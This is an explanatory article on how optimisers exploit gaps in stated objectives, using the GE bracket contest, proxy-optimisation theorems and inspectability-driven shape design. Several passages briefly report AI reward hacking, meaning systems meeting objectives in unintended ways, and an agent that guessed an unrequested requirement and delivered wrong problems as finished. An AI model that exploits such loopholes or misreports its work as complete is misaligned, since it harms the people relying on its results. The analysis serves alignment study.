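# How unstated engineering objectives and changing rules enter AI optimisation

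## What an optimiser is told and what engineers leave unsaid

Design optimisation uses numerical methods to find the best version of a product within stated limits. An engineer describes the product as a set of numbers, chooses one quantity to maximise or minimise, and lists the conditions the design must meet. A computer program, the optimiser, then varies the numbers and keeps the designs that score well. Engineers design wings, buildings, circuits and mechanisms this way.

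The optimiser works only on what the problem statement contains. The people responsible for a product usually also want somebody to be able to inspect it, repair it and keep using it legally. They often add these requirements only after a finished design fails to meet them or a law changes.

A design contest for an aircraft engine bracket is a good example because its problem statement, the arguments over it and the verdicts are all public. In June 2013 General Electric (GE) and GrabCAD, an online community of engineers, invited anyone to redesign a titanium bracket that weighed about 4 lb (1.8 kg). The lightest design that could carry the loads would win, and almost 700 people entered.

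### The bracket as an optimisation problem

The design variables are the numbers the optimiser may change. For a bracket, they could be wall thicknesses and hole positions. In topology optimisation, a method that decides where material should lie within a given space, they are the densities of many small cells. The variables together form a vector $x$, and each value of $x$ describes one bracket.

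The objective is the quantity to minimise, here the mass $m(x)$. A constraint is a limit that a design must respect however well it scores on the objective. GrabCAD's *GE jet engine bracket challenge*, the contest page, gives the requirements, and the main ones fit in a few lines:

$$\min_x \; m(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sigma_k(x) \le 131 \text{ ksi} \;\; (k = 1,\dots,4), \quad t(x) \ge 0.050 \text{ in}, \quad B(x) \subseteq E$$

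Here $\sigma_k(x)$ is the highest von Mises stress in the bracket under load $k$. Von Mises stress combines the stresses at a point into one number, which engineers compare with the yield strength, the level at which metal deforms permanently. GE set the yield strength of this alloy at 131 ksi (131,000 pounds per square inch). The four loads are 8,000 lb straight up, 8,500 lb horizontally outward, 9,500 lb at 42 degrees from the vertical, and a twist of 5,000 lb-in. The thickness of the bracket's thinnest wall is $t(x)$. The last condition keeps the new bracket's shape $B(x)$ inside $E$, the outline of the old one.

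The feasible set is all the brackets that satisfy every constraint. The judges searched it almost as a program would. *The GE Aircraft Engine Bracket Challenge*, by Carter, Erno and colleagues, reports that the judges ranked the entries by volume and started with the smallest. They checked that each fitted the outline, computed its stresses under the four loads, and stopped once ten had passed. An entry got no credit for staying well below the stress limit. One entrant asked whether a stress of 130.9 ksi would be acceptable, and under these rules it was.

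That matters when people care about two quantities at once. One team reported a 480 g bracket with a peak stress of 116 ksi, and later a 580 g bracket with a safety factor of 1.54, which puts its peak stress near 85 ksi. Neither beats the other on both mass and stress. GE ranked brackets by mass alone, which put the 480 g bracket ahead and gave no credit for the heavier one's extra margin. The Pareto front is the set of designs that nobody can improve on one objective without losing on another. In a tutorial on a different bracket, the simulation software maker COMSOL shows that each change in the amount of material available leads to another Pareto-optimal design.

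Mass is also a proxy, a measurable quantity optimised in place of what people want. Airlines want to burn less fuel, and Carter and colleagues estimate that taking one pound off every aircraft in the world would save between $5 million and $9.5 million a year. The judges ranked the brackets by volume, which is in turn a proxy for mass. Volume is proportional to mass as long as every bracket is solid titanium, but one entrant asked how to count unmelted powder trapped inside a hollow one.

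Constraints can also rely on proxies. Computed stress was a proxy for the strength of real metal. All ten finalists passed the simulation, but some deformed permanently when GE built them and loaded them on a test machine. The old bracket's outline was a proxy for the free space around the part. The judges disqualified several promising entries for crossing that outline, though they acknowledged that some would probably have fitted the real engine.

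The winning design performed well when made in metal as well as in simulation. Carter and colleagues report that it cut the weight by 80%, while GE (2014) reports a cut of 84% from an original part it lists at 4.5 lb.

### What the requirements left out

In their textbook *Engineering Design Optimization*, Martins and Ning warn that an optimiser tends to exploit any weakness in the formulation. In their simplest example, an optimiser minimising weight with no lower bound on thickness finds that negative sizes give negative weight. They call such a result the "right answer to the wrong question". An absurd answer like this is easy to spot, but a plausible bracket that fails to meet a requirement nobody wrote down is harder to catch. Theorists have proved that, under certain assumptions, the harm from leaving something out has no limit.

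The entrants found many of the gaps by trying to compute an answer. The page did not at first specify which surfaces the analysis should hold fixed. One entrant wrote that fixing the bolt holes and the base would make a 300 g bracket possible, but that he struggled to get below 430 g when he fixed only the areas under the bolt heads. GE described its analysis about ten days before the deadline. Another entrant asked how far the pin could move under load. It moved 0.25 mm in his simulation of the original bracket, and he thought a bracket optimised for volume might let it move 8 mm or more before failing. A third asked about clearance for the lifting hardware, and GE's next note on clearance gave the gap between the pin and its hole.

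Three further wants have no line in the requirements at all:

- Whether an inspector can find a crack. A technician who needs a flat face for an ultrasonic probe may not find one on a bracket of thin, curved struts.
- Whether a mechanic can reach the bolts. The list fixes the diameter of the nut face but asks for no free space above it for a wrench.
- Whether next year's rules will still allow the material.

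The requirements also leave the bracket's purpose unclear. GrabCAD describes a part that carries the engine's weight during handling and then stays on in flight. Carter and colleagues describe one that supports the cowling, the engine's outer cover, in service. A commenter who had been an army aircraft mechanic asked why crews could not bolt the brackets on before lifting an engine and take them off afterwards. If the brackets are used only for handling, the aircraft would then carry none of their weight in flight, but no choice of $x$ represents this option.

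Automatic checks do not close such gaps. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*, Yang and Wang (2026) had language models turn 50 written briefs into topology-optimisation problems, and ran 13 fixed rules over each problem before solving it. The rules catch faults such as a support that selects no part of the model. They cannot establish whether a washer that the brief never mentions should stay solid, because they test whether a problem is solvable, and a misread problem often is. An agent that guesses and adds a solid pad changes both the feasible set and the total amount of material allowed. Tools for working with the geometry raised the main model's correct outcomes from 37 to 44 out of 50, but they also increased the number of wrong problems that it delivered as finished, and those problems passed the rules. Yang and Wang wrote the briefs and judged the answers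 themselves, so the exact counts deserve some caution.

### Why wants go unstated

Tacit knowledge is knowledge people act on but can't put into words, or don't think to. *It's the Journey Not the Destination* (2020), a survey about genetic algorithms (optimisers that breed and select designs), reports one participant's example of aesthetic constraints, which depend on the designer's experience and are hard to model. The solid washer is a simpler case, where an engineer may leave the requirement out of the brief because every colleague would know it.

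Other quantities are easy to name but slow to evaluate. Under GrabCAD's rules, load at failure and long-term durability were to be considered only for the ten brackets that GE would build. Even the four stress analyses per entry overwhelmed the judges. An optimiser may need to evaluate thousands of designs, so a quantity that takes a day to measure in a laboratory is left out of the formulation, however much people care about it.

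An unstated objective can also belong to a different department. Gray (1990), in *The CAD/NDE Interface*, complained that computers made it ever easier to design high-performance parts "with little regard for their inspectability". The inspectors knew what they needed, but the designers received only rules of thumb, which Gray thought often failed for new shapes in new materials.

Objectives also tend to go unstated when their effects appear late. The benefit of a lighter bracket is visible at the design review, but somebody may lose an afternoon to an unreachable bolt ten years later. *An 'AI in Design' View of Design* (1997) argues that manufacture, maintenance and disposal produce constraints as important as those of function, and that designers who neglect them get products that work but cause problems and costs when they are made, repaired or disposed of.

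A future law is different, because no interview or simulation in 2013 could have revealed the text of a regulation that nobody had drafted yet.

Engineers may leave an objective unstated for several reasons at once. Ease of inspection, for example, is another department's concern, takes a physical model to compute, and brings benefits after years of service. The reason for an omission largely determines which fix can work.

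### Turning the want into a number, showing designs, or starting again

Engineers can turn an unstated goal into a computed measure and add it as an objective or a constraint. Gray asked for a tool that would give designers a figure for inspectability and predict how it changes when they alter the part or the inspection system. Such a measure suits goals that people can describe but have had no quick way to calculate. When they cannot describe a goal, past designs may help. *Generative Optimization* (2024) discusses inverse optimisation, which infers constraints and objectives from earlier solutions, and gives the example of a bicycle maker whose existing models reveal requirements that the user never specified. This inference depends on the old designs having met the goal, and it cannot identify requirements from laws introduced after those designs were made.

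A new measure is also a new proxy. In *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, Yan and Cheng (2026) argue that the scores researchers use to judge generated images may rest on the same assumptions as the scores used to produce them, so both can rise without people liking the images any better. For a bracket, the safeguard is to put known flaws in a real part and see whether inspectors find them.

The alternative is to leave the unstated preference out of the mathematics and let people choose among several designs. *Statistical Physics of Design* (2017) describes set-based design, in which engineers look for a set of feasible candidates instead of a single optimum. Choosing from a set suits tacit knowledge, since a mechanic who could not write a rule for wrench access may still see at once which bracket leaves no room for a wrench. However, the person choosing must be able to see the fault,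 and a picture of a bracket does not show how well ultrasound travels through it. The set must also contain a good design, and ten brackets that differ only by a few grams may all block the same bolt.

Finally, engineers can look at the result, change the objective, the constraints or the design variables, and optimise again. Martins and Ning treat this as normal practice because the first formulation is unlikely to give a valid and practical design. *TO-Agents* (2026), a paper on topology optimisation guided by preferences, describes the hard part as working out, between runs, which change of settings would produce a design the engineers like better.

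GE revised its problem repeatedly. It added the yield strength, removed a dynamic load that should not have been there and corrected the angle of another load. Because answers about the analysis came late, GrabCAD moved the deadline from 26 July to 9 August. By the time of judging, however, hundreds of people had worked to the published rules, so a change that would have been easy in June could have required hundreds of redesigns. The judges felt bound to apply the outline even where they doubted it.

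Asking questions before the first run takes even less effort. When Yang and Wang let their agents question a program that held the correct facts, the main model's remaining errors disappeared, although the agents also asked about briefs that were already complete. A human engineer is a less reliable source. She can answer a question about the washer, but she may not have a ready answer about appearance, and she cannot know what a future regulation will require.

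### An unsaid want and a changed requirement

Adding a previously unstated objective and changing a requirement can look the same in the optimiser's input, because both introduce a new term into the problem. Let $P$ be the problem as stated, and $W_t$ the problem that the responsible people would endorse at time $t$ if they had thought of everything then knowable. If an objective was left unstated, $P$ differs from $W_0$, so the problem statement was wrong from the start. If a requirement changed, $P$ matched $W_0$, but $W_1$ differs from $W_0$.

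A practical test is whether the people who approved the old design would have rejected it at the time if someone had pointed out the disputed feature. GE's engineers would presumably have objected in 2013 to a bolt that no wrench could reach, but they would have had no reason to object to an alloy that was legal then.

If the requirement existed all along but was never stated, the old design was a mistake, and perhaps so was every other part designed from the same template. The organisation needs to change how it writes its problems by involving the inspector and the mechanic earlier, showing them candidate designs, and keeping the new constraint permanently. If the requirement changed later, the old design correctly solved a problem that no longer applies, and longer interviews with the designers would not have helped. The organisation can prepare for such changes by watching for new rules,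 keeping alternative designs in reserve, and making it easier to run the optimiser again, for example with a warm start, which begins the new search from designs found in the old one.

It can be hard to tell an unstated objective from a new one. Yan and Cheng note that users of image generators often clarify their goals by looking at results and revising them. An engineer who dislikes a bracket on sight may likewise be unable to say whether she always wanted something else or has just changed her mind. The prospect of a future law can also create an objective now, even though nobody can list the law's terms. For example, a manufacturer can already want a bracket that it could remake in another alloy without redesigning the engine around it, and can leave that objective unstated.

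To work out later which of the two has happened, engineers need a record of why each constraint was included, which ordinary project files may not contain. Yang and Wang's system logs every step from the brief to the released design, but its specification does not record why each entry has its value.

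## What theory predicts when an objective leaves something out

An engineer who finds that no wrench can reach a bolt can usually add the missing requirement and run the optimiser again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, in a simple model and under certain conditions, there is no limit to how bad the result can get if a requirement stays missing. They had AI systems such as content recommenders in mind, but the mathematics applies equally well to the design of a mechanical part such as a bracket.

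### Several attributes and one shared resource

The state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, each measuring an attribute that a person wants more of. Her utility $U(s)$ and a cost function $C(s)$ both rise whenever any attribute rises. Only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are feasible, and each attribute $i$ cannot fall below a floor $b_i$.

The person cannot change the state herself, so she gives an optimiser a proxy that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes. The optimiser then moves the state from its starting point, by any route through feasible states, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

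A hypothetical bracket has two attributes, strength and access, measured in arbitrary units that can sum to at most 10. Its utility is $\ln(\text{strength}) + \ln(\text{access})$, so each extra unit of either attribute adds less than the one before, and utility falls without limit as either approaches zero. The bracket starts with 2 units of each, and the proxy for utility is strength alone.

| Strength | Access | Utility |
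|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.58 | 0.42 | 1.39 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |

Up to (8, 2), the optimiser can raise strength without reducing access, because part of the resource is still unspent. After that, every gain in strength reduces access. When strength reaches 9.58, the person is only as well off as she was at the start, and beyond that she is worse off. Strength rises throughout, so anyone watching only that proxy would see steady progress. The best design, (5, 5), is much weaker than the one the optimiser is moving towards.

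Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They tried every pair of attributes as the proxy. In each case the person ended up worse off than at the start, though the system produced some benefit early in the run they plot in full.

### The theorem and the idea of its proof

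A first result is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. If access were still above its minimum, the optimiser could raise the proxy by lowering access slightly and spending the freed resource on strength, so the state would not be final.

That need not be harmful, since the floor may be acceptable. The main theorem gives the conditions for harm. It considers, for each utility level $u$, the set of all states that stay within the cost limit and have utility of at least $u$, ignoring the floors. Suppose this set is compact for every $u$, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads out of it. Then for any $u$, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to $u$ or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact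 for some $u$, an optimiser can push some incomplete proxy to its highest value while utility keeps returning to at least $u$.

To see why, set $u$ at 2.20, the utility of the bracket (9, 1). Among feasible brackets with at least this utility, the strongest has a strength of 9. Moving 0.1 from access to strength gives (9.1, 0.9), which is stronger but has a utility of only 2.10. An optimiser that keeps increasing strength as far as possible must pass 9, and every feasible bracket beyond that point has a utility below 2.20. The same argument works for any other $u$, because compactness guarantees a strongest bracket among those with utility of at least $u$, and the low floor leaves room for one more trade of access for strength.

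(The theorem defines utility for all real numbers, while logarithms need positive ones. In the example zero takes the place of minus infinity, so a floor is "low enough" when it is close enough to zero.)

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition that is easier to check. It uses the sensitivity of an attribute,

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

which is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. In the example this is simply 1 divided by the attribute. The set is compact if utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, if each sensitivity never rises and shrinks towards zero as its attribute grows, and if a unit of any attribute always costs at least some fixed amount.

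*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example where the conditions fail. Utility is $x + 2y$, the limit is $x + y \le 5$, and the proxy is $y$. Moving a unit from $x$ to $y$ always raises utility, so the proxy and the true utility peak at the same point, and leaving out $x$ does no harm.

### Holding the other attributes still, or changing the proxy

One remedy is to prevent the optimiser from changing any attribute that the proxy omits. If the proxy is the person's true utility with the omitted attributes fixed at their current values, it equals her utility in every state the optimiser can reach, so any increase in the proxy also increases her utility.

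For the bracket, this means holding access at 2. Strength rises to 8 and stops, and utility rises from 1.39 to 2.77 without falling. Utility cannot reach 3.22, because that would take more access. If access starts too low, it also stays there, so a bracket that begins at (2, 0.5) ends at (9.5, 0.5), with a utility of only 1.56.

The optimiser must keep many attributes unchanged, which is difficult because nobody has listed them. Engineers sometimes protect such attributes indirectly. GE's outline rule, though too strict, preserved the clearances around the bracket even though nobody had specified what needed them.

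The other remedy lets the person check the state at regular intervals and either issue a new proxy or switch the optimiser off. Checking is not enough by itself, because an optimiser can still raise its proxy by sacrificing a lot of access for a little strength. Against the worst possible optimiser, the person's safest policy is therefore to switch it off immediately and gain nothing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume the optimiser is efficient, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the proxy. They also assume that the utility function is concave and the cost function convex, which rules out increasing returns. The person must put the $J$ most sensitive attributes into the proxy each time she updates it, and the state must not move far between updates. Under these conditions, every step raises her utility until the $J + 1$ most sensitive attributes are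 equally sensitive.

At (8, 2) the sensitivity of strength is 1/8 and that of access is 1/2, so she should switch the proxy to access. The optimiser then moves resource back from strength, and utility rises to 3.22 at (5, 5), where the sensitivities tie. If she intervenes late, the optimiser continues to (2, 8) and beyond, and utility is already back down to 2.77 at (2, 8). The sensitivities also tie at (2, 2), where the theorem gives no guarantee, although raising either attribute helps while resource is unspent.

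Combining the two remedies guarantees the best possible state, which neither does alone. At each visit the person puts only the most and the least sensitive attributes into the proxy, and the optimiser holds the others fixed. Suppose the bracket has a third attribute, ease of inspection, whose logarithm is added to the utility, and the limit is 12. From (8, 2, 2) the optimiser first evens out strength and access to reach (5, 5, 2), then strength and inspection to reach (3.5, 5, 3.5). Utility rises from 3.47 to 3.91 to 4.11, and further rounds approach the best value, 4.16 at (4, 4, 4). The combination needs the assumptions of both remedies, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that each is hard to meet in practice.

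Experience with AI systems also supports revising objectives repeatedly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases where these systems met an objective in unintended ways, advises that new objectives "remain untrusted even after extensive experimentation".

### Treating the stated objective as evidence

Both remedies take the proxy at face value. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats it as evidence of what its designer wanted, given the situations she had in mind when she wrote it. In the paper's example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so her reward function (the objective of a learning system) gives lava an arbitrary value.

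Their assumption is that an author tends to choose an objective that would produce good behaviour in the environment she is picturing:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(\beta \, \mathbb{E}\big[\, w^{*\top} \phi(\xi) \;\big|\; \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \big]\Big)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the list of weights she wrote down, $w^*$ the weights she really holds, and $\tilde M$ the environment she pictured. A course of action $\xi$ has features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the time spent on grass. The distribution $\pi$ describes what the robot would do in $\tilde M$ if it followed the written weights. The expectation is therefore the true value of that behaviour, and $\beta$ expresses how good the author is at choosing objectives. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives a probability for each possible $w^*$:

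$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)} \, P(w)$$

where $\tilde\phi$ is the average of the features in the pictured environment and $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over every objective she could have written.

Suppose an engineer pictures only machined brackets, all of which have an access of 2. She could ask for strength, which would produce a bracket with strength 8, or for low cost, which would produce one with strength 4. If she cares only about strength, the probability that she asks for it is $e^{8\beta}/(e^{8\beta} + e^{4\beta})$. If she values a unit of access three times as much as a unit of strength, the two brackets score 14 and 10, and the probability is $e^{14\beta}/(e^{14\beta} + e^{10\beta})$. The two probabilities are equal because access adds 6 to both scores. Her request is therefore no evidence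 about whether she values access, and the optimiser should keep both possibilities open.

3D printing now makes (9.9, 0.1) possible, and a literal optimiser would choose it. Averaging over the possible weights would be no safer in principle, because it amounts to planning with a single average set of weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the plan with the best worst case. Compared with the familiar (8, 2), the printed bracket scores 1.9 higher if only strength matters and 3.8 lower if access matters too. That loss is its worst case, so the optimiser keeps the familiar bracket.

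The comparison with something familiar is essential. Without it, the cautious rule would pick the bracket with almost no access, because the worst-case raw score is 9.9 for the printed bracket and 8 for the machined one. Of the reference points tested, the average features from the pictured environment worked best.

In the experiments, the pictured map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. Robots that used the method ended up in lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally, even when they had no sensor reading that identified lava. The task was much harder for every method when a classifier first sorted each square into known terrain types. The robots that followed the reward literally did worse there because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

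The experiments used small grid worlds with linear rewards, and the method has two limits that matter for design. A cautious robot avoids a pot of gold as readily as lava, so a cautious optimiser might reject a new bracket that was better in every way. The true objective must also be among, or close to, the possibilities the method considers. If none of the optimiser's features respond to wrench access, it cannot represent uncertainty about how much wrench access matters.

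Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that using the method well will depend mainly on asking the objective's author follow-up questions. Designers could answer some of these by comparing finished designs. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the author's job easier by having her write a separate objective for each environment, from which the robot infers a common one. An engineer could write one objective for factory assembly and another for repair on the wing without having to balance them herself.

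### An objective as an incomplete contract

Economists studied gaps in contracts long before AI researchers studied similar gaps in objectives. No contract covers every circumstance, because the parties overlook things, a court may be unable to enforce some terms, and thinking through and drafting every case costs too much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell see close counterparts in AI, where designers make mistakes, some sources of value are hard to measure, and engineering time is expensive.

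Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield developed this comparison in 2019. They argue that human contracts work despite their gaps because law and culture supply implied terms. A machinist hired to make the lightest bracket that carries four loads would probably call the customer before delivering one that couldn't be bolted on. If he delivered it anyway, the customer could argue that any competent machinist knows bolts must be reachable. An optimiser given the same instruction lacks this background. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that could fill gaps as people do.

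The proposal describes a goal more than a method. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls it mostly a conceptual framework, and offers a principal-agent optimisation problem that researchers can solve. Guessing to fill gaps is also risky, as Yang and Wang found when an agent added a solid pad that the brief had not asked for.

Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift effort towards whatever their employer can measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this result to AI systems. The analogy is limited because a contractor has interests of his own and may hide what he is doing, whereas the bracket optimiser has no such interests and does harm simply by raising strength. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) similarly argues that, for AI models in general, optimising an incomplete criterion can be enough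 to cause failure without any deception, and that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps.

### How well the assumptions fit engineering

In the model, attributes always compete once the resource is used up. Real designs often have slack, like the bracket at (2, 2), and removing a needless rib may both save weight and make room for a wrench. Economists distinguish substitutes from complements. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that effort on one task makes further effort on a substitute harder and further effort on a complement easier. Where access and low mass are complements, leaving access out of the objective may do little harm. On the Pareto front, though, by definition no attribute can improve without another getting worse, and a good optimiser will usually reach the front.

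The model also assumes that more of an attribute is always better, which is often untrue in engineering. Once the wrench fits, extra room has little value. A minimum clearance is therefore a natural fix, provided someone has thought of access. It raises the lowest value access can take, and the theorem predicts harm only when that value is low. If the rules require an access of at least 1, maximising strength leads to (9, 1), with a utility of 2.20, which is worse than the best design but better than the start.

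Neth makes this objection in general terms. The theorem shows that optimisation would do severe harm if the floors were low, but they may not be. He also argues that compactness is too strong an assumption, because it excludes any utility with a worst possible value. Most engineering losses have such a limit. An unreachable bolt means a redesign, and even a missed crack that brings down an aircraft is a finite loss.

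However, limiting the harm does not make the proxy good. Neth points out that even if utility is compressed into a range between 0 and 1, optimising the proxy still leads towards the same poor corner of the feasible set. He prefers a condition he calls Balance, which is based on the best feasible states. If every best state keeps at least one omitted attribute above its floor, as (5, 5) does, an optimiser that settles with all the omitted attributes at their floors cannot have found a best state.

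Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also work with bounded rewards. In reward hacking, a system exploits a loophole in its objective. They observe that most known examples are benign and that changing the objective typically fixes them. Under their conditions, catastrophe requires a highly capable system, random behaviour is safe, and limiting capability by the right amount produces good results. In the example, stopping at (8, 2) is such a limit. The right amount is hard to know in advance. Choosing at random from the strongest half of the brackets whose attributes sum to 10 gives an average utility of 2.61, but choosing at random from the strongest tenth gives 1.25, below the starting value.

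An ordinary design optimiser produces only a drawing, which people can test before they build anything. GE identified its weak finalists by testing them on a machine. An automatic controller that acts on a running plant leaves people less time for such checks.

Including every attribute in a proxy does not guarantee a good result either, because the proxy may trade them off at the wrong rates. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove that when the feasible set is bounded, for any point on the Pareto front, even the one the person likes least, some proxy of this kind leads the optimiser to a state she values no more than that point. For the bracket, the proxy $99 \ln(\text{strength}) + \ln(\text{access})$ includes both attributes but peaks at (9.9, 0.1). The paper proves only that bad proxies exist and makes no claim about how likely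 anyone is to choose one. Still, an engineer who adds a term for access should vary its weight and look at the resulting brackets.

The new term can also measure the wrong thing. For example, an inspectability score that rises as a part gets smaller could lead the optimiser to shrink the part instead of making its flaws easier to find. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a related mistake, rewarding a means as if it were the goal, in systems that act repeatedly over time. In its main example, a proxy gives an intermediate state one-twentieth of the reward for the real goal, and the best policy under that proxy is to stay in the intermediate state forever. Rewarding clear space above a bolt could be a similar mistake, because the space is only a means to a quick repair.

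The model's least realistic assumption for engineering is that the person can see the whole state each time she updates the proxy. An engineer can see a blocked bolt in a drawing if she thinks to look, but the drawing won't show poor inspectability, and the cost of slow repairs may take ten years to appear. If she updates the proxy only when that cost appears, the updates are ten years apart, while the guarantee depends on small changes between updates. The model also lets the optimiser move back from (8, 2) to (5, 5) as easily as it moved the other way. That is realistic for drawings, but much less so once a factory has paid for tooling.

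Finally, utility in the model never changes. The theorem and its remedies deal with wants that the person already has but did not write down. Inverse reward design relies on the same assumption. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states that the designer knows the true reward implicitly. However, she does not know about a future ban on an alloy, even implicitly. She can change the proxy when the ban arrives, but the guarantee of steady improvement applies only to a single fixed utility.

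## Shaping parts so that ultrasound can find their flaws

Gray asked for a tool that would give designers a numerical measure of how easily a part could be inspected. Thirty years later, in *Component shape optimisation for enhanced non-destructive testing*, Singh, Mulholland and colleagues (2020) computed such a measure for ultrasonic inspection and used an optimiser to reshape beams to improve it.

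### How an echo reveals a flaw

Ultrasonic testing sends a short pulse of high-frequency sound into a part and records the echoes. A crack or a pore reflects some of the pulse, and the echo's delay gives the flaw's distance from the probe. Compression waves travel through steel at about 5,900 m/s, so an echo from a flaw 30 mm below the probe arrives after about 10 millionths of a second. The flaw's size is harder to judge because the wavelength in steel is about 2 mm at 3 MHz, so a 3 mm flaw is only one and a half wavelengths wide and shows up as a blur.

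Inspectors get a better picture with an array, which sends and receives from many positions on the surface. Each position sends a pulse in turn while all of them record, so $n$ positions give $n^2$ recordings. A computer then takes every point $x$ in the part and works out when an echo from there would have reached each receiver:

$$t_{sr}(x) = \frac{d_s(x) + d_r(x)}{V}$$

Here $d_s$ and $d_r$ are the distances from $x$ to the source and the receiver, and $V$ is the speed of sound. The computer adds up all the recordings at those times. If there is a flaw at $x$, the echoes reinforce one another, and otherwise they mostly cancel. Engineers call this the total focusing method.

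Ultrasonic inspection works well for a point that can be reached by short, straight paths from many positions on the surface. An inside corner, such as the one where the upright web of an I-beam meets its flange, blocks some of those paths and leaves a blind spot beside it. This is a concern because stress concentrates at such corners. A conventional ultrasonic array is also a rigid, usually flat block that needs a liquid or gel between itself and the metal, and it cannot sit properly on a thin, curved strut.

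3D-printed parts often combine these problems. Park, Tilson and colleagues (2024) explain in a NASA report, *Agency Additive Manufacturing (AM) Certification Support Team (AACT) Risk Reduction*, that ultrasonic inspection works best on smooth, continuous surfaces within the inspector's reach, while printing encourages complicated shapes with internal features and rough surfaces. The mill can inspect the plain plate or bar for a machined part before anyone cuts it, but a printer makes the metal and the final shape at the same time. Printed metal also tends to contain far more small flaws than rolled or forged metal.

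### Why the inspector's advice comes late

*Design for Inspectability* (Cantero-Chinchilla, Booker and colleagues, 2024) reports that designers usually fix a part's shape to satisfy loads, standards and budget before the quality team looks for a way to inspect it. By then changes are expensive, so the inspectors normally adapt to the shape. In one industrial case, aerospace panels with complex joints took twice as long to check as to make. In the worst case, a company makes a part that it can't qualify for use.

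Some of the causes are organisational. Designers may not know how the product will be maintained, and the customer who pays for long inspection shutdowns is often not the company that designed the part. Written standards do not always help. Cantero-Chinchilla and colleagues cite the British nuclear regulator's warning that components designed to one section of the American boiler and pressure vessel code often cannot meet the inspection requirements of another.

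The complaint dates back to at least 1968, when *The Impact of Inspectability Requirements on Spacecraft Design* traced the consequences of an actual spacecraft part that nobody could inspect. The American Society for Nondestructive Testing still has to argue, in *Designing for Inspectability*, that design teams should ask at the very beginning of a component's development how they will examine it.

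### A map of what ultrasound can reach

An optimiser can account for inspectability only if it can be computed quickly for every candidate shape. Singh and colleagues chose laser ultrasound because it suits awkward shapes. One laser heats a spot on the surface, which expands and sends a wave into the metal. Another measures the tiny movement of the surface when the echo returns. The method needs no contact with the part, so any point on the surface that the lasers can reach can act as a source and a receiver.

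For each point $x$ in a two-dimensional cross-section, they calculate the strength of the echo that a tiny flaw there would produce:

$$E(x) = \frac{1}{n^2}\left|\sum_{s}\sum_{r}\frac{S(\theta_s)\,R(\theta_r)}{\sqrt{d_s(x)\,d_r(x)}}\right|$$

The sum runs over every pair of source and receiver. $S$ is the strength of the wave the laser sends towards $x$, and $R$ is the receiver's response to a wave arriving from $x$. Both depend on the angle $\theta$ from the perpendicular to the surface. In steel, the laser sends no wave straight into the metal and its strongest wave at 60 degrees, while the receiver responds most to a wave that arrives straight on. A flaw therefore shows up best when the surface around it offers a range of angles. The square root accounts for the wave weakening as it spreads out in two dimensions. A pair contributes nothing if a corner blocks the straight path between $x$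 and the surface.

Calculated at every point, $E$ is a map of the part's sensitivity. The objective is the lowest value anywhere on this map:

$$\max_{\Omega}\; \min_{x \in \Omega} E(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(\Omega) = V_{\text{req}}, \quad \partial\Omega \subseteq K$$

$\Omega$ is the shape, $V(\Omega)$ its volume and $\partial\Omega$ its boundary, which must stay inside a band $K$ around the original outline. Because the score is a minimum, the optimiser can improve it only by improving the worst point. An average would let good coverage in most of the beam compensate for a blind spot in one corner.

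The volume constraint is essential because without it an optimiser could keep raising its score by shrinking the part. Halving the part's size keeps all the angles the same and halves all the distances, so $E$ doubles at every point. Scaling the whole beam down to 59% of its size would raise the lowest sensitivity by 70%. Singh and colleagues anticipated this and fixed the amount of material in advance.

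### Seventy per cent more sensitivity in an I-beam

Their first optimiser changes only five numbers that describe the cross-section of an I-beam: its depth, the width and thickness of its flanges, the thickness of its web and the size of a small piece in each inside corner. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of 50 beams and breeds new ones for 500 generations, looking for the lowest value of

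$$\Phi = w\,\big|V_{\text{req}} - V\big| - \min_x E(x)$$

with the weight $w$ set at 0.5. A beam with the wrong volume pays a penalty, and among beams with the right volume the one with the best worst point wins. Singh and colleagues ran the search four times with wider and wider bands for the boundary. The table gives their results in pixels, and its last column adds an estimate of how stiff each beam would be in bending.

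| Band width | Depth | Flange width | Flange thickness | Web thickness | Corner depth | Lowest sensitivity | Bending stiffness (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 50 | 9 | 18 | 1 | 3.08 | 100% |
| 2 | 80 | 50 | 9 | 18 | 2 | 3.73 | 100% |
| 10 | 83 | 45 | 9 | 17 | 2 | 3.76 | 100% |
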